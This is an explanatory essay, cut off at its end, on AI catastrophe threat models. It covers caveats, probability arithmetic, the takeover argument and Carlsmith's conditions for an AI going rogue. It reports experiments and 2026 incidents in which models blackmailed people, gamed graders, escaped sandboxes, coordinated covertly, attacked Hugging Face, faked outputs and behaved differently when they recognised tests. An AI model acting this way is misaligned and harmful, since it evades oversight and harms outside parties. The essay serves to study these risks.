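# Threat models for the transition to transformative AI, and the caveats attached to them

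## What a threat model is and what a caveat does to it

An account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe is usually called a *threat model*. Philosophers, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have published many of them. In some, AI systems take control away from people. In others, people use AI to kill on a large scale or to seize a country. In a third kind, people slowly lose their say over the economy and the state without any attack.

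Most threat models concern AI more capable than any that existed when they were written. They therefore have to start from claims about the future: that AI will keep improving, that it will reach a certain level within some number of years, that a certain mechanism will work as described. These claims usually come with caveats. How worried a reader should be depends on how the caveats affect the conclusion, and working that out takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

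### Transformative AI and powerful AI

The term *transformative AI* is about ten years old. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He meant AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of three ways:

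- AI systems could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that then drives a change of that size.
- They could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the change.

This definition is based on effects, so a system that sped up science enormously would count even if it were poor at most other things. It does not require *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which commonly means a machine that can do everything a person can.

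People tend to take "transformative" to mean a smaller change than the definition requires. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most newcomers misunderstand the definition, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds so similar. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution dwarfs the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes distinguishing several levels of transformation, because this very high bar excludes some important changes. For example, AI surveillance might permanently change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent and still fall far short of an industrial revolution.

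Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term *powerful AI* to "AGI", Business Insider reported in October 2024. He repeats his definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of such systems. By this definition, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and it can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

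Amodei defines his term by what the AI can do, and Karnofsky defines his by what happens to the world. AI can meet one definition without meeting the other. A fairly narrow system could transform society, and a country of geniuses could exist for some time before much of society had changed.

### The parts of a threat model

Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines a threat model as "a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe". Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, uses "catastrophe" to mean human extinction or another outcome that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as a permanent dictatorship. *Threat Models (AI)*, a page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines the term more loosely as "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out", then cites a stricter definition from the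 AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides giving his personal views, Shah says a threat model needs a *development model*, which explains how people come to build AGI, and a *risk model*, which explains how that AGI leads to catastrophe. Many familiar stories have only one of the two. The "utility maximiser", an imagined AI that ranks all outcomes on a single scale and always acts to reach the highest, has a clear risk model, since power, resources and its own survival would help it with almost any goal. But the story does not explain how anyone would come to build one, so Shah cannot put a likelihood on it. Large language models are a plausible path to AGI, but without an account of how they would cause a catastrophe, nobody can tell which precautions would prevent one.

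Shah's own candidate has both halves. Developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. When the world changes (his example is a pandemic), the system adapts competently and continues to have large effects, but it no longer does what people want. He thought AGI was more likely than not to arise this way, though he considered this debatable. He also insists that both halves be about the same kind of AI, so fast progress in language models does not by itself make the utility maximiser more likely.

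Even a complete threat model rests on claims about the future. Bales describes two ways to handle these claims. An author can argue that they are plausible, or can assume them and ask what risk follows. A threat model that takes the second approach is *conditional*.

His own threat model is conditional. He assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world in the coming decades, that change stays slow enough for people to keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent seeks unlimited resources. He also assumes that AI improves quickly and spreads through the economy and the armed forces. Under these assumptions, he asks whether a set of interacting harms could end in catastrophe. The assumptions describe only the start of the scenario, and some of them may no longer hold by its end.

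Other threat models assume what Bales rules out, such as upheaval within days or weeks. Both kinds can be sound, because they describe different futures. Simply adding up their risks would treat all of those futures as certain, so each risk has to be weighted by how likely its model's assumptions are.

Bales does not claim that the catastrophe he describes is inevitable, or even the most likely outcome. He compares the exercise to NASA's planning for a space mission, where engineers study failures that are plausible enough to be worth preventing, without having to prove that any of them will occur. That is a reasonable standard for deciding what to investigate, but much too low for a forecast. Readers who mistake a conditional threat model for a forecast will think it is a stronger claim than it is.

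Amodei's essay falls between the two kinds. He argues briefly for his premise, mainly from *scaling laws*, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. He then says he will assume the premise is "at least somewhat correct" and goes on to the dangers.

### Five kinds of caveat

A caveat is a stated condition or doubt that limits what a threat model claims. Amodei gives his most general caveat near the start of the essay, under the words "Acknowledge uncertainty". He writes that his concerns could turn out to be moot in plenty of ways, and that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, and even if it does, some or all of the risks may not materialise. There may also be risks he has not thought of.

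The paragraph runs several doubts together, and more turn up later in the essay. It helps to sort them into five kinds.

In a *timing* caveat, the author allows that AI may arrive later than expected. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be very near but says it "could also be considerably further out". Ten years earlier, Karnofsky thought that very high uncertainty was the only defensible position on timing. A timing caveat changes the date but not the rest of the story, although a later date gives people longer to prepare.

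A *progress* caveat is that AI may stop improving, or slow down so much that it never reaches the level in question. Amodei, for example, writes that if exponential progress continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

A *mechanism* caveat expresses doubt that AI would cause the predicted harm, even if it develops as predicted. Amodei gives one when he says that the risks may not materialise even if AI does advance quickly. He gives another about *misalignment*, meaning AI that pursues ends its developers did not intend. He calls it a real risk, but does not accept that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable, or even probable.

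*Completeness* caveats concern what the author has left out. Amodei says that nobody can list all the unknown unknowns, and Bales notes that his list of harms omits AI's effects on the climate. Unlike the other caveats, these should lead a reader who takes them seriously to think the total risk is higher than the listed risks suggest.

*Lag* caveats distinguish when a technology arrives from when it affects society. Amodei writes in a footnote that even if powerful AI is close in a technical sense, many of its consequences may take a few years longer. He does not find this very reassuring, since he thinks slow adoption will "merely buy us time".

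Caveats are sometimes lost in retelling. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a news report on the essay, quoted the words "which is not certain", but it also attributed to Amodei a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses will be here within a year or two. His stated premise was only that there is a decent chance of that, and a very strong chance of it happening within the next few years.

### The arithmetic of a caveat

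*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the argument for human extinction to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper then classifies the "survival stories" in which humanity lives on into the far future. If the argument is valid, at least one premise must be false in each story. Timing and progress caveats are doubts about the first premise, and mechanism caveats are doubts about the second.

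With probabilities in place of flat assertions, the same structure becomes a formula:

P(harm) = P(premise) × P(harm if premise) + P(no premise) × P(harm if not)

The premise is whatever the threat model assumes, such as that powerful AI arrives within a given period. All four quantities refer to that same period. The second half of the formula is there because weaker AI can do harm too.

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the premise has a probability of 0.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 if it holds and 0.02 if it fails. The total chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06, or 6%. Then a critic argues convincingly that progress may stall, and the probability of the premise falls by half, to 0.25. The total becomes 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.04, or 4%.

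| Invented case | P(premise) | P(harm if premise) | P(harm if not) | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 6% |
| Premise half as likely | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Harm half as likely if the premise holds | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.5% |
| Premise certainly false | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 2% |

Halving the probability of the premise cut the total risk by a third but left unchanged the conditional risk of 0.1, which is what a conditional threat model is about. Someone who thinks powerful AI is unlikely can still accept every step of Amodei's reasoning about what it would do. To refute the threat model, a critic has to dispute the mechanism and argue that the 0.1 should be far smaller. A caveat about timing or progress, however well founded, cannot refute it. Such a caveat can still matter a great deal for policy, because a government deciding how much to spend on a danger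 needs to know the total risk as well as the conditional one.

The quantities in the formula also change over time. Amodei's doubts about progress shrank over 2026, which amounts to raising P(premise). By June he was writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors.

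P(harm if premise) can also change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI development doesn't carry a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on how societies govern them. He argues that good choices can make the risk very small, though never zero. This makes threat models hard to score afterwards, since a correct warning may lead people to take precautions that prevent the catastrophe.

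### Caveats that cover every outcome

An author can also hedge too much. Suppose someone writes that AI may bring catastrophe soon, later or never, by the route described or some other. No possible event would count against that claim. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely under that theory than under its rivals. A theory that fits every observation equally well gains no support from any of them, and it gives nobody a reason to act differently.

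*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes roughly this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone once it became more powerful than people. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu write on behalf of the company Mechanize and have a stake in the matter, since they say critics accuse their work of endangering the world. They object to how Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence. The two cite cases of AI models blackmailing and cheating as signs of alien drives, but when models behave well, they answer that developers trained the models to seem friendly, so good behaviour reveals little about their motives.

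The critics are right that if bad behaviour raises the probability of a theory, good behaviour has to lower it by at least a little. The drop may be small, though, if a dangerous system and a safe one would both behave well most of the time. But the book's central claim can be tested, since it would be refuted if an AI far more powerful than people, built with present methods, left everyone alive. That test comes too late to be useful, which is a reason to hold the claim with less confidence and to look for predictions about weaker systems.

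Amodei's "Acknowledge uncertainty" paragraph would fail the same test on its own, since it allows for fast or slow progress, harm or no harm, and risks nobody has named. The rest of the essay is easier to prove wrong, because in it he claims that there is a very strong chance of powerful AI within a few years, and that continued exponential progress would make AI better than people at essentially everything in about that time. The second claim would be wrong if exponential progress continued and AI still fell well short of that level.

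## AI systems that take power against human wishes

In the most widely discussed threat model, AI systems gain control over human affairs against the wishes of the people who built them. This is called an *AI takeover*. It is the extreme case of *loss of control*, which means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Loss of control can be limited to a few days and a few companies' networks, and it happened on that scale in July 2026. No takeover has happened, so the case for expecting one rests on an argument, and experiments and incidents can test only some of its steps.

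### The argument step by step

Amodei traces the usual argument back at least 20 years. In full, it has five steps:

1. Companies train AI systems to do many kinds of work on their own, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.
2. Behaviour can score well for reasons the developers did not intend, so a system may end up with goals that nobody chose.
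3. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. A system that has learned this on a great many tasks will seek power in the real world too.
4. As long as people can retrain it or shut it down, a system that understands its situation does better to behave well. Its developers see the good behaviour and give it more responsibility.
5. Eventually AI systems become able to win a conflict with people. They then have no more reason to behave well, and they take control.

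The second step has small, uncontroversial examples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, which earned the same score.

Researchers call the third step *instrumental convergence*. Amodei argues that AI could carry out the fifth step by taking over existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or by speeding up the building of new ones. This step may seem the most far-fetched, since software has no body, but he doubts that AI would need robots, because people already do a lot of work for others they have never met.

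### The strong version

Yudkowsky and Soares accept every step and think each follows almost automatically from the one before. The prediction in their 2025 book that everyone would die is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humanity at nearly every mental task.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them part by part. They compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food, because sugar provided energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Nobody watching early humans could have predicted that. Similarly, an AI that people train to be helpful could come to want something only loosely connected with helpfulness, and the best possible world by its standards would probably have no people in it. It could want people gone without hating them, because they would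 be using resources it had other plans for and might build a rival AI.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not claim to know how the AI would win. It compares humanity to a beginner playing a strong chess program, who can be sure of losing without being able to predict the program's moves. The book also argues that developers would get only one real attempt, because they can practise on systems too weak to take over, but their methods have to work on the first system that could. Engineers face a similar problem with a space probe, which they cannot repair after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

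The point about a single attempt is the strongest part of this case because it holds even if dangerous goals are fairly rare. The evolution analogy is weaker. It makes it very plausible that an AI's goals will drift somewhat from what it was trained for, but it gives little evidence about how far they will drift, and most people still enjoy plenty of things that were good for their ancestors. AI developers can also inspect and retrain their systems many times during development, which natural selection could not do.

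### Amodei's weaker version

Amodei thinks people who hold the strong version mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He objects above all to the hidden assumption that an AI system single-mindedly pursues one coherent, narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that a language model instead picks up many humanlike motivations, or *personas*, from the huge amount of human writing it first learns from. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out every step from the goal alone.

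Amodei's argument is statistical. AI systems develop many strange behaviours, for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and more will be as companies train models to finish longer tasks. Some of the coherent ones will be destructive, at first on a small scale. Amodei suggests several ways this could happen. A model might absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction, or take a moral principle to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for its treatment of animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all other players. It might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without having calculated that power would be useful.

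He compares this with people. Most grow up with decent values and keep to them, but something goes wrong in a few, and some of those do terrible harm. A very powerful AI could go wrong in a similar way.

This version of the argument does not require every AI system to seek power, so evidence that most models are kind or muddled would not refute it. But it leaves the sizes of the two fractions almost entirely open. If both are tiny and developers catch most of the bad cases, the risk could be very small.

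### When seeking power would make sense for an AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith earlier broke the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each. His essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* lists three sets of conditions that an AI must meet before it seeks power in the way the argument describes.

One set of requirements concerns *agency*. The AI has to be able to make plans and choose between them, and the plans have to drive what it does. It has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and it has to consider plans that involve "going rogue", meaning seeking power in ways that people did not intend.

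The AI also needs a *motivation* to take power. It has to care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes would have little reason to try to take over a data centre.

The *incentives* also have to favour going rogue overall, and Carlsmith thinks people often skip this part. It isn't enough for power to be useful. The AI compares its best rogue option with its best ordinary one, and the comparison depends on its chance of success and on four values. In symbols, which are not Carlsmith's, going rogue is the better choice if

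p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is the chance of success and A is how much the AI values the power it would gain. I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying. F is how much it dislikes a failed attempt, and S is how satisfied it would be with the ordinary option.

Suppose A is 100, I is 20, F is 100 and S is 10 (these numbers are invented). If the chance of success is 50%, the left side is 40 − 50 = −10, and the AI does its job. If the chance is 99%, the left side is about 78, and the AI goes rogue, even though its motives are the same.

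Carlsmith uses this comparison to show the assumptions behind the classic argument. In much of the older literature, the AI is so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over very easily and in many different ways. Then p is close to 1, so failure hardly matters, and I is close to 0, because the AI can pick a route that it does not mind taking. The inequality reduces to A > S, and an AI that slightly prefers ruling the world to not ruling it will take over. If takeover is difficult, the other terms matter again, and the conclusion no longer follows from instrumental convergence alone.

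He expects AI systems to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because companies want AI that can run long projects. He is much less sure about the incentives, but finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent system could have an easy path to power, especially if progress becomes very fast, as it might if AI systems build their own successors. Developers can change both sides of the inequality, however. *Motivation control* changes what the AI wants, and *option control* changes what it can get away with. Societies prevent crime in both ways, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking doors.

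### Experiments on misaligned behaviour

Amodei cites three experiments on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In one, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived and undermined Anthropic employees who gave it instructions, believing that it should resist evil people. In another, researchers told Claude it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from the other major developers often did the same.

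The third result is the most informative. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and then behaved destructively in other ways, which Amodei describes as Claude deciding that it must be a "bad person". When the researchers instead told Claude to cheat, explaining that this would help them find flaws in the training environments, the wider bad behaviour stopped. A sentence of explanation should not change an AI with one fixed goal so much, so this result fits Amodei's picture of personas better than the strong version.

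Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, tested something closer to the second and fourth steps of the argument. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers and an automated grader scores them. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained this way does what its developers want or what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish between these, because both usually lead to the same behaviour.

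The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented certain claims as fact. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a single training run that included no safety training.

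| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On coding tasks, too, the grader's supposed preferences tended to influence behavior more as training went on. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a control pairing that left out the grader, for which the gap stayed small and fairly flat.

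This is good evidence that training can produce a goal nobody chose, but weaker evidence for takeover. Wanting a high score is very different from wanting control of the world, and OpenAI does not release models without safety training. The method also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and the fourth step of the argument is about the second kind.

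### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. Each agent (a copy of a model working on its own) ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the problems, and some may have no solution.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

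Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack for about a week. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn the significance of this.

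OpenAI asked two outside groups, the AI evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Within four hours of the first contact, the agents had found a way to cheat on any of the problems. But they believed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer if it detected cheating, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. The most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to find out how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, and the break-in did not improve the agents'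 scores.

The agents' motive matters more to the takeover argument than the damage they did. They were trying to pass a test, and some stopped working on their own problems to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it arose from a mundane goal. However, Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More than 7% of transcripts contained faked outputs, but the ones the investigators saw were tests that anyone could easily spot.

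The agents were also divided. Some read the board, reasoned that the activity was unethical and left. Others took steps to stop the transfer of private data. One agent had doubts about attacking a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". In Carlsmith's terms, inhibitions varied from agent to agent and could give way quite easily.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests. It says its later measurements showed that the instructions and controls of its public product could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR and Redwood did not examine the safeguards, so both claims rest on OpenAI's word.

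METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In October, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described a similar incident from its own security tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no harm.

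Such cases are rare relative to the amount of work AI systems do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that models had got into real outside systems. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about, and nothing else as severe. Anthropic's monitoring of a later model, Mythos 5.1, caught the model working around safety controls or switching off permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Anthropic says that these actions served the user's task and that it found no independent goal or long-term deception. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly describes current misalignment as unintended actions that models take to score well, in ways that are "still somewhat incoherent" but becoming more coherent.

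### How far alignment training carries over

The argument's second step would matter less if developers could reliably train good values into their models. Anthropic's researchers reported mixed results in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026), a set of experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test made of fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from what the test measured. Documents explaining the values Anthropic wants Claude to have also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test, but separate audits found no such improvement.

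In December Jack Lindsey set out the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over much further than others, while Lindsey was describing how the work usually turns out. Together they make it hard to accept Yudkowsky and Soares' claim that present methods are bound to fail, but they also count against Amodei's hope in January that training at the level of character would be surprisingly robust. Neither account covers how such training would hold up in a system that no longer faced the threat of correction.

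### Three objections

Critics say that researchers trap the model by building situations in which bad behaviour is the logical next move, then act surprised when it misbehaves. The shutdown experiment is open to this complaint because its employees were fictional. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar, unnoticed traps. He adds that Claude's "bad person" behaviour arose in Anthropic's real training environments.

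The 2026 incidents partly strengthen his reply. Nobody meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. But all the agents were taking a test in breaking into software, with reduced safeguards, and in Anthropic's four incidents the test instructions wrongly described Claude's environment as a simulation. A model that attacks a target it believes is simulated is mistaken about the facts, which is less worrying than not caring whether the target is real.

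Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by re-creating the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The entrapment objection is therefore a good reason not to read laboratory rates as forecasts, but it is no longer a reason to dismiss the behaviour.

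Amodei doubts the argument that many AI systems would limit one another's power, as people do. AI systems may vary far less than people, because companies share training methods and may build most systems from a handful of base models, so one flaw could appear in many systems at once. A few bad systems could also do great damage if technology favours attackers over defenders.

The Hugging Face agents illustrate his worry, because hundreds of them joined in and the ones that objected did not stop the rest. But most were copies of a single model, so the incident is weak evidence about rivalry between different models. OpenAI's monitoring, which also relies on AI, flagged the agents' activity very well when the company ran it afterwards. AI systems may be able to check one another if people assign them the job, give them the means to interrupt and switch them on, but the incident gives no reason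 to expect such checks to arise by themselves.

Testing can be relied on to catch the problem before release only if models behave in tests as they would elsewhere. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. When researchers altered the internal workings of another model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. The results from Højmark and colleagues also give reason to doubt such tests, since a model that aims to please its grader will do well on any test it recognises.

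Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, was announced in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) noted that it was less prone to leave its sandbox. Help Net Security reported that, in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, a less capable model. This improvement is harder to interpret because Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a broader problem, reporting that the institute's pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

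Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox less often, which could be due to better training or to better recognition of tests. The same question had already come up about other models that behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported in October that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about which explanation was right.

Testing still finds problems. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping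 a model internal does not make it safe. Reports of what employees believe are weaker evidence than a published test, but they suggest that pre-release testing can reveal dangers even if it cannot show that a model is safe. The objection also leaves out the risk that a model escapes control before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's did in July.

### Evidence that would separate the two versions

Yudkowsky and Soares expect some incidents, and so does Amodei, so a rise in incidents would do little to show which side is right. Their arguments imply different outcomes as AI systems become more capable and developers get better at training them.

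If the strong version is right, more capable systems should converge on seeking power regardless of who trains them or how, and apparent fixes should fail once a system no longer expects to be corrected. If Amodei's version is right, problems should remain varied and depend heavily on the details of training, and better methods should make them rarer even as capability grows. The drop from 39% to 3.1% fits Amodei's version, but it is weaker evidence because Mythos 5.2's outputs express suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models.

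Researchers could also look for goals that persist across tasks. The agents in the Hugging Face incident gathered access in order to pass a test. The evidence for the strong version would be much better if many copies of a model, working on unrelated tasks, pursued the same unintended goal even when doing so lowered their scores. Interpretability research might find such a goal inside a model before it showed in the model's behaviour.

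Carlsmith's inequality suggests a third test: varying how likely a model thinks it is to succeed. Højmark and colleagues note that their method could measure tendencies other than reward-seeking, because it changes what a model believes without announcing a test. Researchers could use it to convince one copy of a model that oversight has ended and another that oversight is as strict as before. If both copies behaved well, the fourth step of the takeover argument would look doubtful for that model. If the first copy began to gather power for its own purposes, Amodei's objection that the pessimists rely on theory would be much weaker.

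So far the evidence fits Amodei's version better. The unintended goals that researchers have found mostly concern scores and tasks, some agents refuse to take part in bad behaviour, and changing the instructions can remove a whole pattern of it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that these systems are too weak to take over, and that the change they fear comes only when a system is strong enough to succeed. Experiments on weaker systems cannot fully rule that out, but each more capable generation that behaves well when it believes it is unobserved should make it less likely.

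## Individuals and small groups that use AI to cause mass harm

An AI system that does exactly what its user wants can still contribute to a catastrophe if the user wants to kill many people. Deliberately using AI to cause harm is called *misuse*. In this threat model, the misusers have little power of their own, such as a lone attacker, a cult or a terrorist cell. The danger comes from them, whatever the AI's own goals turn out to be.

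### Motive and ability

Amodei takes his argument from an essay that computer scientist Bill Joy wrote roughly 25 years earlier. Mass killing requires both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality. Such a person has a lot to lose and is unlikely to want to kill strangers. If ability and motive tend to exclude each other, very few people have both.

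There have been exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they could not make or obtain one. Aum tried, but its member Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, lacked the expertise and resources.

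Amodei fears that AI will give people who want to cause mass harm the ability they lack. He worries less about a model revealing a single dangerous fact than about it guiding someone of average ability through a long process and helping whenever something goes wrong, much as technical support helps people fix their computers. A loner who gained a virologist's skills this way would still lack the virologist's reasons not to misuse them.

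Evidence suggests that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the claim that ability and motive rarely occur together. Amodei replies that if an attack takes a lot of skill, the people who succeed at it must be skilled, however rare the motive is among skilled people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people have the training for a biological attack and one of them wants to carry it out. Of 10 million untrained people, 1,000 want to, or 1 in 10,000. Untrained people are ten times as likely to have the motive, but the only person with both motive and ability is trained. If AI gave everyone the training, the number of people with both would rise from 1 to 1,001.

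This reply works for attacks that take a lot of skill, but it would not explain a high proportion of educated people among terrorists whose attacks take very little skill. If that pattern exists, educated people may not have a weaker motive than others.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who could use AI for a biological attack may not want to. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people, and might take months of patient work. Amodei thinks this reluctance is weak protection. Terrorists with an ideology, such as the 9/11 hijackers, are often willing to put in a lot of time and effort. The methods murderers favor also change over time. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any new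 technology to explain the change.

He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. He worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years, because only one of them needs to have the motive. That makes the risk real but very hard to estimate, since nobody knows how many people have the motive and would persist.

The same reasoning explains why he worries about small actors causing destruction but large actors seizing power, which is a separate threat model. An actor has to overcome everyone else to seize power, so the main concern is the strongest actors. Causing destruction only takes a form of harm that is much harder to prevent than to cause. Small actors far outnumber large ones, and defenders would have to stop all of them.

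### How much AI helps with biology

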